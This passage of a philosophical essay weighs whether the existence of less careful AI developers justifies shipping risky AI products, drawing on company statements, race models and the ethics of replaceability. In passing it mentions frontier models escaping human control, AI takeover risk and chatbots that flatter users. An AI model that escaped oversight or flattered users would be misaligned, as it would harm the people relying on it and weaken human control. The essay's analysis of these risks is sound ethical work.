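# The Safer-Alternative Argument: When Does the Existence of Less Careful Products Justify Shipping a Risky AI Product?

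## What the safer-alternative argument claims

The safer-alternative argument is that a careful developer should release a risky product because less careful developers already supply it or soon will. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies this argument to artificial intelligence (AI) in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document it uses to shape Claude's character. The company acknowledges that its position is peculiar, because it builds AI while thinking that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this "a calculated bet" and reasons that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers less focused on safety.

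Slingshot AI, a much smaller company, makes a similar argument for Ash, its chatbot for people who want to talk through stress, loneliness or relationship trouble. In its July 2025 launch release, the company contrasted Ash with general-purpose assistants "designed to tell users what they want to hear". Neil Parikh, a co-founder, told Tech Brew (2025) that his team had worked hard to make Ash challenge its users, whereas popular chatbots flatter them. In slides that the US Food and Drug Administration has posted on its website, Slingshot compares Ash's replies with those of an unnamed "AI not designed for wellbeing". In one example, a tired user writes at three in the morning, wanting to keep chatting, and the unnamed assistant offers topics while Ash suggests sleep. Slingshot does not state the other half of the argument, that people will confide in some chatbot whatever Slingshot does.

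Sam Altman, OpenAI's future chief executive, used this reasoning in May 2015, before the company existed. He wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could almost certainly not stop itself from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Musk helped to found OpenAI, and years later launched another company, xAI. Tan (2025) notes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. OpenAI, which began as the safer alternative, had become the less careful rival in Musk's version of the argument. Several companies can each believe that they are the careful one, but they cannot all be right.

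### The developers and the risks

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are frontier developers, which means they train AI models at or near the most capable level. Their leaders do not dispute that the work is dangerous. In 2023 the chief executives of the first three signed a statement, quoted at the start of Tan's paper, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI has since given more concrete evidence in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), where it placed a model, Astra, in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

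Consumer products carry more ordinary dangers and reach many people. According to KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*, OpenAI engineers told the psychiatrist Tom Insel that about 5% to 10% of ChatGPT's users relied on it for mental health support. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million users at the time, so that would be 40 to 80 million people. The same article counted about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store. ChatGPT both runs on frontier models and is one of the "worse products" from which a company such as Slingshot hopes to draw users.

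### The premises

Developers usually state the argument in a sentence or two, but it needs five factual premises and a final moral step.

1. **The harm would happen without us.** This is a claim about the counterfactual, meaning what would happen if the developer did not ship. It depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would do what the developer declines to do. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, puts replaceability very high. Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast".

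2. **Our product is safer.** The comparison here is with whatever people would otherwise use. It concerns marginal risk, the risk a product adds to that of the products already available. Absolute risk is the whole risk a product poses, whatever else is on the market. A product can be dangerous in absolute terms and still satisfy this premise, provided that the others are worse.

3. **It draws users from worse products more than it creates new ones.** Displacement occurs when users move to the safer product from a more dangerous one they would otherwise have used. Market expansion occurs when people use the safer product who would otherwise have used no such product. There can also be spillover, which is extra use of the more dangerous products caused by the safer one's presence, as when somebody gets used to confiding in a careful chatbot and then tries a careless one.

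4. **Our entry does not make rivals more reckless or the product more acceptable than it should be.** A new competitor may set off a race to the bottom, in which companies cut safety to avoid falling behind. The worry has some experimental support: in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, people playing a simplified AI race (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026) chose the unsafe option more often when they lagged. A respectable entrant may also bring legitimation, the process by which users, investors or regulators come to see a doubtful kind of product as normal.

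5. **We will stay careful.** The first four premises describe a careful developer, and the developer has to go on matching the description after launch, when a rival catches up or investors want growth. Frontier developers offer a frontier safety policy as assurance, that is, published rules for which safeguards a more dangerous model requires; Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

6. **If all this holds, shipping is morally permitted, or even required.**

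The argument needs all five factual premises to be true, so it is weaker than any one of them looks. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. This figure is not an estimate, because real premises are not independent and some are matters of degree that trade off against each other (a much safer product can attract more new users without undermining the argument). But it shows how a developer can sound convincing on each premise separately and still have a doubtful case.

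Evidence about markets and safety tests can overturn the first five premises, but it cannot settle the sixth, which is a moral claim. A person might accept all of the developer's factual claims and still think it wrong to take part in a harmful trade merely because somebody else would.

### Four other reasons for shipping

Companies usually combine the safer-alternative argument with other reasons, some of them good. Those reasons need separate proof and can hold even when the safer-alternative argument fails.

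The most obvious other argument for shipping is that the product does good. Parikh told Tech Brew that Slingshot grew out of a wish to ease the shortage of mental health providers, and the company's slides conclude that the benefits of access outweigh a low remaining risk. If that is true, Slingshot may ship Ash even if no other chatbot exists, and an unnamed competitor's bad replies can't make it true. The slides therefore contain two arguments, and a regulator could accept either without accepting the other.

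Anthropic has long given research as a further reason. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it argues that safety work needs frontier models, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level and because some safety methods work only on large models. This is a reason to train such models, but it does not by itself justify selling them. Anthropic itself separated the two steps. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public, and began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The research case for selling models also depends on funding, and Askell and colleagues write that commercial success pays for research on frontier models. The strength of this reason then depends on how much of the revenue goes into safety research and whether the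 company could have raised the money another way.

They say commercial success also gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. They hope for a race to the top, in which competition leads other companies to adopt one company's safety practices. A company could have this influence without taking any users from a worse product, and it could sell a much safer product without influencing legislators or competitors. The appeal to influence overlaps with the fourth premise, since both concern how a company's entry affects everybody else. But the premise requires only that entry do no damage, while a developer who appeals to influence claims that entry will make things better.

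OpenAI has relied more on the argument that society needs time to adapt. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes how the company held back GPT-2, an early language model, when it still expected powerful AI to arrive in one jump. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and favours releasing each one to learn from its use and let people adjust, which it calls "iterative deployment". This would be a reason to ship even if OpenAI had no competitors, but it requires progress to be gradual enough for the lessons of one model to apply to the next. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* presents gradual progress as the view of one of two schools of thought, which expects AI to behave like a "normal technology" and leave society a chance to adapt. The same reason can also support a limited release, which may teach nearly as much as a general one. OpenAI lists restricting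 a model to constrained settings or trusted users as options when its risks are too high.

### Permitted or required

The sixth premise does not distinguish between two conclusions. The weak conclusion is that the developer may ship the product but would also do no wrong by holding it back. The strong conclusion is that not shipping would be wrong, because people would then suffer harm that the developer could have prevented.

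The strong conclusion, that the developer is obliged to ship, also requires a duty to prevent harm by entering the market. Shipping must be better than the developer's other uses of the same staff and money, such as publishing its safety methods for rivals to copy or campaigning for rules that bind everyone. The evidence must also be firmer. If nobody can tell whether a new chatbot will reduce harm overall, a developer might still claim permission to release it, but could hardly claim an obligation to do so.

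Most of the statements above are closer to the weak conclusion. Altman wrote that it "would be good" for someone other than Google to go first. Askell and colleagues describe a bet that taking part is better than abstaining, but say that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. They also accept full responsibility for what Anthropic does, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the counterfactual excuses it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman in November 2026, goes further and calls it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, but bases this on scientific discovery, medical treatments, new businesses and national security. This is a strong conclusion drawn from the benefits of AI, and it would need a defence even if every rival were careful.

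The difference matters most when a company considers delaying a release. Under the weak conclusion it may wait whenever it has doubts, but under the strong one each month of waiting counts as harm to the users of worse products, so caution begins to look irresponsible.

### Harm to each user and harm to everyone

For a consumer product, harm grows with the number of users, and one can at least write down the sum. Let *a* be the rate of serious harm among users of the careful product and *b* the higher rate among users of the worse one. If *M* people move across and *N* people are new to such products, shipping reduces harm when

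*M* × (*b* − *a*) > *N* × *a*.

Suppose the careful product seriously harms one user in 100,000 and the worse one harms five. If 200,000 people switch to the careful product, eight of them avoid harm, but 800,000 newcomers would cancel that gain because eight of them would be harmed. The break-even point is therefore four newcomers for each person who switches. For a product only twice as safe, the break-even point is one newcomer per switcher, and in that case the third premise is exactly right as worded.

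The sum assumes that newcomers would have been safe without a chatbot, and this can be wrong in either direction. Someone with no other support may be worse off alone, while someone else may have had people to turn to. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died after telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. One case cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, but it does show that this kind of harm falls on a particular user and the people around her. Investigators can count such cases, and a company can change or withdraw the product in response.

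If a frontier model escapes human control, the harm reaches people who never used it, as well as the developer and its rivals. Tan models how this shared risk affects a race between two developers of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. In his simplest case, the winner takes everything. The developer that deploys first pays a cost *I* and has a probability *π* of its AI being safe, in which case it wins a prize *V*. Otherwise, a catastrophe occurs and each developer loses *D*. The developer that waits wins nothing and faces the same risk of losing *D*. Deploying first is therefore worth *πV* − *I* more than waiting, however large *D* is, so the threat of catastrophe gives neither developer a reason to let the other go first.

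Now suppose that a developer believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. Its advantage from going first becomes

*π*(self) × *V* − *I* + *D* × (*π*(self) − *π*(rival)).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It expresses the first two premises of the safer-alternative argument algebraically. Because the term grows with *D*, the developer who fears catastrophe most has the strongest reason to hurry.

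Suppose, for illustration, that the careful developer's AI has a 90% chance of being safe and the rival's has an 80% chance, with a prize of 100, a cost of 20 and a catastrophe of 1,000. Going first is worth −30 to the careful developer, and letting the rival go first is worth −200. Going first is therefore the better of the two, but it is worse than the zero that both would get if nobody deployed. Tan calls situations in which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". Real decision-makers might well enter it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of lagging behind a rival could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

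The reasoning so far assumes that the rival will certainly deploy. If the rival might hold back, a developer who considers only the catastrophe should go first only when the rival is more likely than not to deploy. If the developer also considers the prize and the cost, a 15% chance that the rival will deploy is enough. A company with a great deal to win will therefore find the first premise easier to accept than a disinterested observer would. The company may also help make the premise true. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

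Tan's race has a single winner, whereas frontier developers today have products on the market at the same time, so a safer model adds its risk to the risk from the others. With the same figures, and assuming that the two systems fail independently, the rival alone poses a 20% chance of catastrophe and the two together pose a 28% chance. For the careful developer's entry to reduce the danger, it would have to lower the rival's own risk from 20% to about 11% or less, whether by setting an example, sharing safeguards or driving the rival out of the market. Winning over ordinary users achieves little, because one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe and a person planning an attack will look for the model with the weakest safeguards.

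The comparison also sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. If the rival's AI were 80% likely to end in catastrophe and the careful developer's 70%, the saviour premium would be as large as before. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That limit is a judgement about absolute risk, which a developer has to add to the safer-alternative argument because the argument depends only on the difference in risk between products.

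## Whether it matters morally that someone else would do it

The purest case of the careful entrant is George, a chemist in a famous example that Bernard Williams (1973) gives in *Utilitarianism for and against*. George has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he is opposed to it. The older chemist answers that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and is likely to push the research along faster. He admits in confidence that this other man's zeal alarms him, which is partly why he wants George in the job.

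In the example, someone else will take the job if George doesn't, and that person will probably do more damage. A company would struggle to prove the equivalent about its competitors. There is also only one post, so George keeps the zealot out by taking it, whereas a company that launches a careful chatbot leaves the careless ones on sale. "Someone else would do it" can therefore hardly justify the company if it doesn't justify George, and even if it does justify him, the company still has to show that its case is like his.

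### George's integrity

A utilitarian judges an act by the total well-being that results from it. By that standard George should take the job, because his family gains and the research slows down. Williams thinks a utilitarian would find this obvious. The verdict depends on what Williams calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as for what they do. Under this doctrine, if George refuses the job, he is responsible for the extra research the zealot does.

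Williams thinks this is the wrong answer. He compares George with Jim, a botanist who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one himself. Here Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right and Jim should shoot, though he denies that this is obvious. He argues that in both cases the utilitarian ignores each person's special responsibility for what they themselves do. People build their lives around certain commitments, and Williams finds it absurd to expect a man to drop one whenever other people's plans mean that dropping it would produce the best overall outcome.

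A natural objection is that George is squeamish and puts his own discomfort above the lives that a slower weapons programme might save. Williams replies that George's reluctance expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, so it is more than a discomfort to weigh against other people's losses. Calling him squeamish does not show that he has judged badly.

Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), is less sympathetic to refusing to take part in a wrong that others will do anyway. He calls the view behind such refusals the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's Nobel lecture, which praised the brave man who lets the lie come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that other people will probably suffer for this man's purity. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion, the only thing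 a wicked old woman ever gave to a beggar, to pull her out of a lake of fire. Other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them off because the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover admires people like Solzhenitsyn, but he thinks we can admire someone's character and still believe that he chose wrongly.

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, grants Williams the case of George but denies that it generalises. Integrity counts against a job only if the job violates a person's deep commitment, and many people have no such commitment against working in, say, finance. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may loathe oil companies because she cares about the people harmed by climate change. If she could help those people more from inside an oil company, integrity would require her to revise her loathing. MacAskill's model is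 Friedrich Engels, who hated working at a capitalist firm but did so to fund Karl Marx.

The example of Engels supports an AI developer less than it seems to, because one more firm hardly strengthened the capitalism he opposed, whereas a frontier developer builds the thing it fears, as George would. But the integrity objection also has limited force against a company, because it concerns what a person can live with. A researcher who thinks the work is wrong has good reason to stay out of the laboratory, though this does not show that the launch wrongs anyone else, and if everyone with scruples stays out, all the jobs will go to zealots.

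### Beans, arms and weapons research

Glover began with two defences made at the time, from scientists working on chemical weapons and from supporters of British arms sales to South Africa. Both groups admitted that the work was bad but said others would do it anyway. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then prime minister, still using this defence in 2002, when he told critics of Britain's defence industry that if it closed, another country would supply the arms. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse a hired killer or a gas chamber attendant, since somebody can always be found for such jobs. He still takes it seriously because he is a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, and if the result really is the same either way, a consequentialist seems to have no grounds to object.

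Glover first rejects a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits find a hundred villagers eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits return, but they now have moral doubts and change their method. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit leaves believing he has harmed nobody, though the villagers are as hungry as they were the first time. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act carries its fraction of that harm. By the same reasoning, a developer whose chatbot makes each of a million users very slightly lonelier is still to blame, even if no single user can notice the difference.

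The bean case does not settle the weapons chemist's, because a bean that a bandit leaves stays in the bowl, while someone else will do the research if George refuses. The cases would match only if a spare bandit were ready to replace each one who dropped out. Glover responds by considering everything else that follows from the chemist's choice. A chemist who refuses can look for useful research, which the other applicants might not have bothered to do. His refusal may lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he must deceive his employer every day, and the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life.

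Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. One resignation from a laboratory might lead to more in the same way, although Glover admits that nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go.

Glover also admits that side effects will not always tip the balance. If the chemist is obscure, has a large family to feed and has almost no chance of other work, taking the job may be right. George is nearly in that position. A prominent AI company is not, because its staff could easily find other work and people would notice its refusal. Glover draws the same contrast when he says that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously.

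### Two gunmen

Derek Parfit worked on a harder version of the problem, in which no single act makes a difference but the acts together kill. Two men shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither man shortened his life. *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit, 1984) argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it adds no harm by itself. This principle would condemn every developer in a dangerous race, including those whose absence would change nothing. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson) notes that Parfit's case for the principle rests mainly on intuitions about harms like this one, where more than one of the acts would have been enough on its own.

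Parfit then changed his mind. In Parfit (1988), *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, he withdraws the appeal to sets of acts and judges each gunman separately, by what that man had reason to believe. There are several possibilities:

- If neither man knew about the other, each expected to kill, and each acted wrongly.
- If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in making the agreement, because neither would have fired without it.
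- If there was no agreement and each fired only because he was certain that the other would, a consequentialist cannot fault either shot, though he may fault the motive.

The last possibility looks like an AI race in which every company builds because the others will. But it excuses the gunmen only if each is certain that the other will shoot. Parfit adds that a consequentialist should hold his fire if he loses nothing by doing so and there is the slightest chance that the other man will hold his. AI companies are rarely that certain about their rivals, and they can talk to them. When two companies each announce that they must build because the other will, each announcement gives the other company its reason to build, which makes them uncomfortably similar to the gunmen who made an agreement.

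Holding back does have a downside if the others carry on, and here Parfit supports the developer's case. He describes cases in which the best outcome requires two people to change course together, and a person who changes alone makes things worse. He warns that in such cases "it can be disastrous to ignore what other people will in fact do." A company that withdrew from a race on principle, leaving only reckless competitors, might be an example.

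Another of his cases shows why the developer has to find out whether the market is already full. Wounded men lie in a desert, and many helpers each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will carry it to them. While the cart has room, each extra pint gives every man another drop, and the helper should pour. Once the cart is full, any extra pint overflows and helps nobody. Harm can work the same way. If everyone who wants a chatbot to confide in already has one, another product may add no new users, but if the market still has room, every launch adds some.

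### Subtracting the replacement

MacAskill turned replacement into a general method for choosing a career. By this method, the effect of taking a job is what one would achieve in it minus what one's replacement would achieve. In his example, Sophie could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, and if she turned this one down, a slightly less able person would take it and save nine. Sophie would therefore save one additional life a week by taking the job.

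Subtracting the harm a replacement would have done can make harmful work count as a net benefit. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity. Somebody else would have done the job and produced at least as much carbon dioxide. Emissions harm everyone a little, so if she causes slightly less than her replacement would, even her supposed victims are better off. MacAskill says the world's poorest people would all ask her to take the job if they were well enough informed. She differs from a surgeon who kills one patient to give his organs to five others, because the dead patient has an obvious complaint. She is more like Jim, who shoots a man the soldiers would have shot anyway.

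Often, however, a replacement would have harmed different people. A trader who speculates in wheat makes different trades from the person who would otherwise have had her job, so some of the people she hurts would have been fine if she had not taken it. MacAskill thinks she may still take the job if she does not intend the harm and causes less of it than her replacement would. He compares her to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people to one. He says this reason holds even if trading pays no more than her other options, so it does not depend on her having more to donate to charity, and the safer-alternative argument relies on the same reason. If she causes at least as much harm as her replacement would, her case is closer to bombing a munitions factory knowing that civilians will die. The good she does must then be much greater than the harm, so it would not be enough to save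 a hundred and one people by killing a hundred civilians.

Frontier models and consumer chatbots fall on different sides of this line. If a careful frontier developer lowers the total chance of a catastrophe, it lowers it for everyone, and nobody has a complaint. But lowering the total is difficult because each new system adds a risk of its own. A chatbot company changes who is harmed. Suppose that in the earlier example, where switching spares eight people, the product attracts 400,000 newcomers instead of 800,000. The launch then harms four people who would have been safe. Nothing was threatening those four, so the launch is more like the bombing case than like diverting a train, and sparing eight people may not be enough to justify harming four. The newcomers did choose to use the product, which helps the company's case if they understood the risk, but a desperate user may not have understood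 it.

MacAskill does not think the subtraction justifies every job. He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man, concentration camp guard or child trafficker. He argues that someone with a conscience could hardly do such work, that doing it would make it harder to persuade others to take up philanthropy, and that the moral reasons against it are far stronger than those against a job at an oil company. This is a large concession, since a slow and reluctant camp guard would do less harm than a keen one. His example of a justified case is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler did not intend the harm his factories did, and he deliberately ran them worse than another manager would have.

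AI companies do not intend harm either, so on this test they belong with Schindler rather than the guard. But people admire Schindler partly because he made fewer shells. A company that enters a dangerous field and then works as fast as its rivals cannot claim that part of the defence.

The subtraction also has to cover a long enough period. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* considers a weapons designer who wants to save her country from an aggressor, and points out that her design will outlast the emergency and pass out of her control. Its historical example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who pressed for research on an atomic bomb from 1935 until the Manhattan Project began in 1942. Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany never built one, and the weapon still existed after the German threat had ended.

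### When the replacement is only partial

All this assumes that a replacement turns up. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, thinks that people in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, assume it far too readily. Some firms hire everyone who is good enough. He gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example, and argues that a person who joins such a firm takes nobody's place, so the firm simply has one more employee. Even an ordinary employer will not always fill the gap. In the textbook model of a labour market, one extra applicant raises total employment by

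*e*(demand) / (*e*(supply) + *e*(demand)),

where the two terms measure how strongly employers and workers respond to a change in pay. If they respond equally, half of the new applicant's work is a true addition and half replaces work that others would have done. Kuhn adds that real hiring is so opaque that nobody can usually work out the answer for a particular job.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied under the essay that the addition is typically between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job, and agreed that this is too much to ignore. Another commenter thought Kuhn went too far about firms like Jane Street, because a firm that hires everyone above a certain standard will raise that standard as its field fills up.

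George's case for taking the job is weaker if he might not be replaced. Suppose the zealot would do ten units of damage and George four. If the zealot is certain to take the job when George refuses, George prevents six units by accepting. If the chance that anyone will replace him is only 50%, refusing leads to five units of damage on average, so accepting prevents just one. Below 40%, George does more harm by accepting than by refusing. Taking part reduces harm only when the chance of replacement is greater than the careful person's harm divided by the careless person's. A developer whose product is ten times safer than its rivals' therefore needs only a better than 10% chance that they would release theirs if it held back, while one whose product is only slightly safer needs to be nearly certain.

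### Taking part in a wrong

Many people will feel that this arithmetic misses the point. The essay that quotes Blair imagines some young men who come upon an old man alone. One of them is determined that somebody should rob him, and nobody can talk him out of it. If one of the others commits the robbery, he is plainly to blame. The example shows that people are responsible for what they do even when someone else was ready to do it. The essay goes too far, though, when it says that an act with bad consequences is wrong on any consequentialist theory, because a consequentialist compares an act with the alternatives, as Glover does.

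However, a person can be responsible for an act without having acted wrongly. Schindler was responsible for the shells he produced, but he was right to run the factories. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic similarly takes full responsibility for its actions and defends them as the better bet. Schindler differs from the robber because he did not share the aim of the enterprise he joined and used his place in it to work against that aim. Complicity is therefore a stronger objection to an employee who helps a reckless company pursue its aims than to one who works to make its product less dangerous.

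Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying the risk of AI takeover, considers this problem in his own case in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025). He was about to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He assumes that an employee strengthens whatever their organisation is doing, so working for a harmful organisation will normally do harm. The employee's particular work may outweigh that harm, but moral rules might still forbid it. Carlsmith leaves that question open in general, though his intuition is that some people he knows are doing the right thing by working on AI safety inside institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to do harm on balance.

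### If everyone in the same position did the same

Another old test is to consider what would happen if everyone acted as you propose to. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible, so none should. Glover thinks this test fails once one describes the act properly. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a utilitarian's description of an act must include every feature that affects the outcome. The question is then what would happen if every qualified scientist accepted such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. Nothing would change, which was the chemist's starting point. If one leaves out how other people will behave, following the test can lead to disaster. For example, a country in a nuclear stand-off might reason that everyone ought to disarm, disarm alone, and be destroyed.

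The test holds up better when applied to AI companies. The description that suits the developer is "a company that is more careful than its rivals", but a company can act only on its belief that it fits that description. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each presented themselves as a more careful alternative to someone else. The rule they actually follow is that any company that believes it is more careful should enter the field. If every company follows that rule, the field fills with confident companies and the race speeds up. A better rule would make permission depend on something that reckless companies could not claim just as easily, such as an outside comparison of the products.

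Fairness gives another reason to keep the test. Glover thinks that a person who stops helping to push a car up a hill wrongs the others because they must push harder, but that someone who doesn't vote in a safe election burdens nobody. Pomona College's lecture notes on his essay, *Making No Difference* (2021), object that people who care about fairness think leaving one's share to others is bad in itself. A company that profits from a dangerous market while more scrupulous firms stay out is open to the same complaint, even if its entry changes nothing.

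In Carlsmith's essay, the justification for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, depends almost entirely on the safer-alternative argument. He puts the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future at 10% or more, and he thinks the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify anyone, including Anthropic, in building it. The only viable justifications, he writes, "appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways". He adds in a footnote that some people make a bad version of this appeal because they want to be part of the action.

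If Carlsmith is right, a frontier developer cannot appeal to the good its product will do. It also faces an objection that he discusses in another footnote. The AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. On some theories of rational choice, a player should follow the policy it would want everyone who reasons like it to follow, which for an AI company would mean not racing.

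Carlsmith replies that some companies and would-be entrants say they will go ahead regardless of what anyone else does. Their choices do not depend on the same reasoning as Anthropic's, so Anthropic cannot get them to hold back by holding back itself.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, because a policy of mutual restraint is useless against someone who will not restrain himself. But it supports less than a developer might want. It relies on what rivals say, and a company may talk more recklessly than it would act if everyone else had stopped. The reply also covers only the rivals who would never cooperate. Suppose one company is determined to race and four careful ones are wondering whether to join it. The presence of the reckless company may justify one careful competitor, but it is much harder to see how it justifies four, which would also race against each other and could coordinate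 among themselves. And a developer that says it is building because others are should be willing to stop when they do. Carlsmith accepts this, and says that Anthropic should be ready to take part in the right sort of joint effort to hold superintelligence back.

### When a better version was affordable

So far the developer has had two options, to ship or not to ship, but a real company can also ship something better. Williams concedes that his examples artificially limit the alternatives, and that George's case is especially open to this complaint.

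Suppose that careless chatbots harm fifty people a year. A company could stay out of the market, or launch its product as it stands and reduce the number to forty. It could also launch with a much better system for recognising users in crisis, which it could easily afford, and reduce the number to twenty. Launching the plain version is better than staying out, but it still seems wrong. Comparing the product with its rivals hides this, because any improvement on them looks like a good deed.

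Joe Horton described the same structure in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). Two children are about to be crushed under a collapsing building, and you can save one or both, but either way you will lose your arms. You may refuse, because the sacrifice is so great, but you may not give up your arms to save only one child when you could save the second with no further sacrifice. It then seems to follow that if you are not going to save both, you ought to save neither. That conclusion is strange, because it means leaving the child you would have saved to be crushed. The puzzle depends on a point Parfit made in *Correspondence* (1979), that even when two heroic acts are both optional, a person who chooses the one that does much less good is open to criticism.

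Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), describes a similar puzzle in business. A tug captain who demands an outrageous price to save a sinking ship leaves the crew better off than if he had sailed past. If he was free to sail past, it is hard to explain how the rescue can be worse than doing nothing, yet people condemn him for taking advantage. The safer-alternative argument often relies on the same idea, that a company cannot do wrong by improving matters if it was free to stay out of the market.

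We can resolve the problem by asking why the company was free not to launch. In Horton's example, the size of the sacrifice explains why a person may stay away, but someone who has already accepted that sacrifice can no longer use it as an excuse for leaving the second child. A company that has decided to launch has likewise accepted the expense of launching. It can cite only the extra cost of the better system, which is small by assumption. The right complaint is therefore that the company should have shipped the better version, and critics can make it without claiming that the company should have left users with worse products.

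If the better system takes a year to build, however, waiting for it means losing ten people in that year. Launching at once and adding the better system later gives the best result, provided the company does add it. If the company would lose interest after the launch, waiting gives the better result from the middle of the second year onwards. A company that justifies shipping early by pointing to a planned improvement is therefore asking the public to trust its plans as well as its comparison with rivals.

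### Which moral views accept the premise

Consequentialists accept that it matters what others would do, and they reach the strong conclusion as well as the weak one, since they think staying out of the market is wrong if entering it gives the best result. But they must also consider what the people who work at the company would otherwise have done. Carlsmith says he feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without Anthropic, but warns that one must also imagine its staff working elsewhere. A company that has gathered much of the world's safety talent might do less good than it seems to, because some of those people could have been more useful in governments, non-profits or rival laboratories.

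People who believe in rights against harm can also accept the premise, but on narrower terms. They would let a developer enter the market only if it does not intend the harm, and either nobody's prospects get worse or the harm averted is much greater than the harm done. Even then, they would not require it to enter. Followers of Williams would also reject such a duty, and would add that a person whose deepest commitments forbid the work does wrong to take it. People who think everyone should follow the same policy would accept entry only while the developer's rivals would not cooperate.

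Under an absolute prohibition, it doesn't matter that someone else would do it. If it is always wrong to expose all of humanity to a serious risk of extinction without its consent, then it is wrong even for the most careful company, whatever the others do. Glover distrusts such prohibitions because nobody has produced a workable list of them, and because a person who obeys one alone may leave everybody worse off. Carlsmith comes close to this prohibition when he writes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human. He treats this as a reason for rules that would bind all companies at once, and does not conclude that Anthropic should now shut down by itself. But he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

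## Whether the harm would happen without you

Anyone who rejects an absolute prohibition has to ask what rivals would do if the careful developer held back. Amodei's prediction that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" combines three estimates, all of which MacAskill's subtraction needs: how much of the withheld product others would supply, how soon, and how dangerous their version would be. A developer may be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. Holding back prevents two years of harm if a rival is certain to appear but needs two years. The careful developer has no reason to hurry if a rival will appear tomorrow with an equally safe product.

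### How much others would supply

In standard economic theory, when a seller withholds a small amount of a product, buyers compete for what is left and the price rises. The higher price leads other sellers to produce more and some buyers to buy less. The size of each effect depends on the elasticities of supply and demand. The elasticity of supply, *e*(supply), is the percentage by which other sellers increase their output when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, *e*(demand), is the percentage change in what people buy after the same price rise, and it is normally negative.

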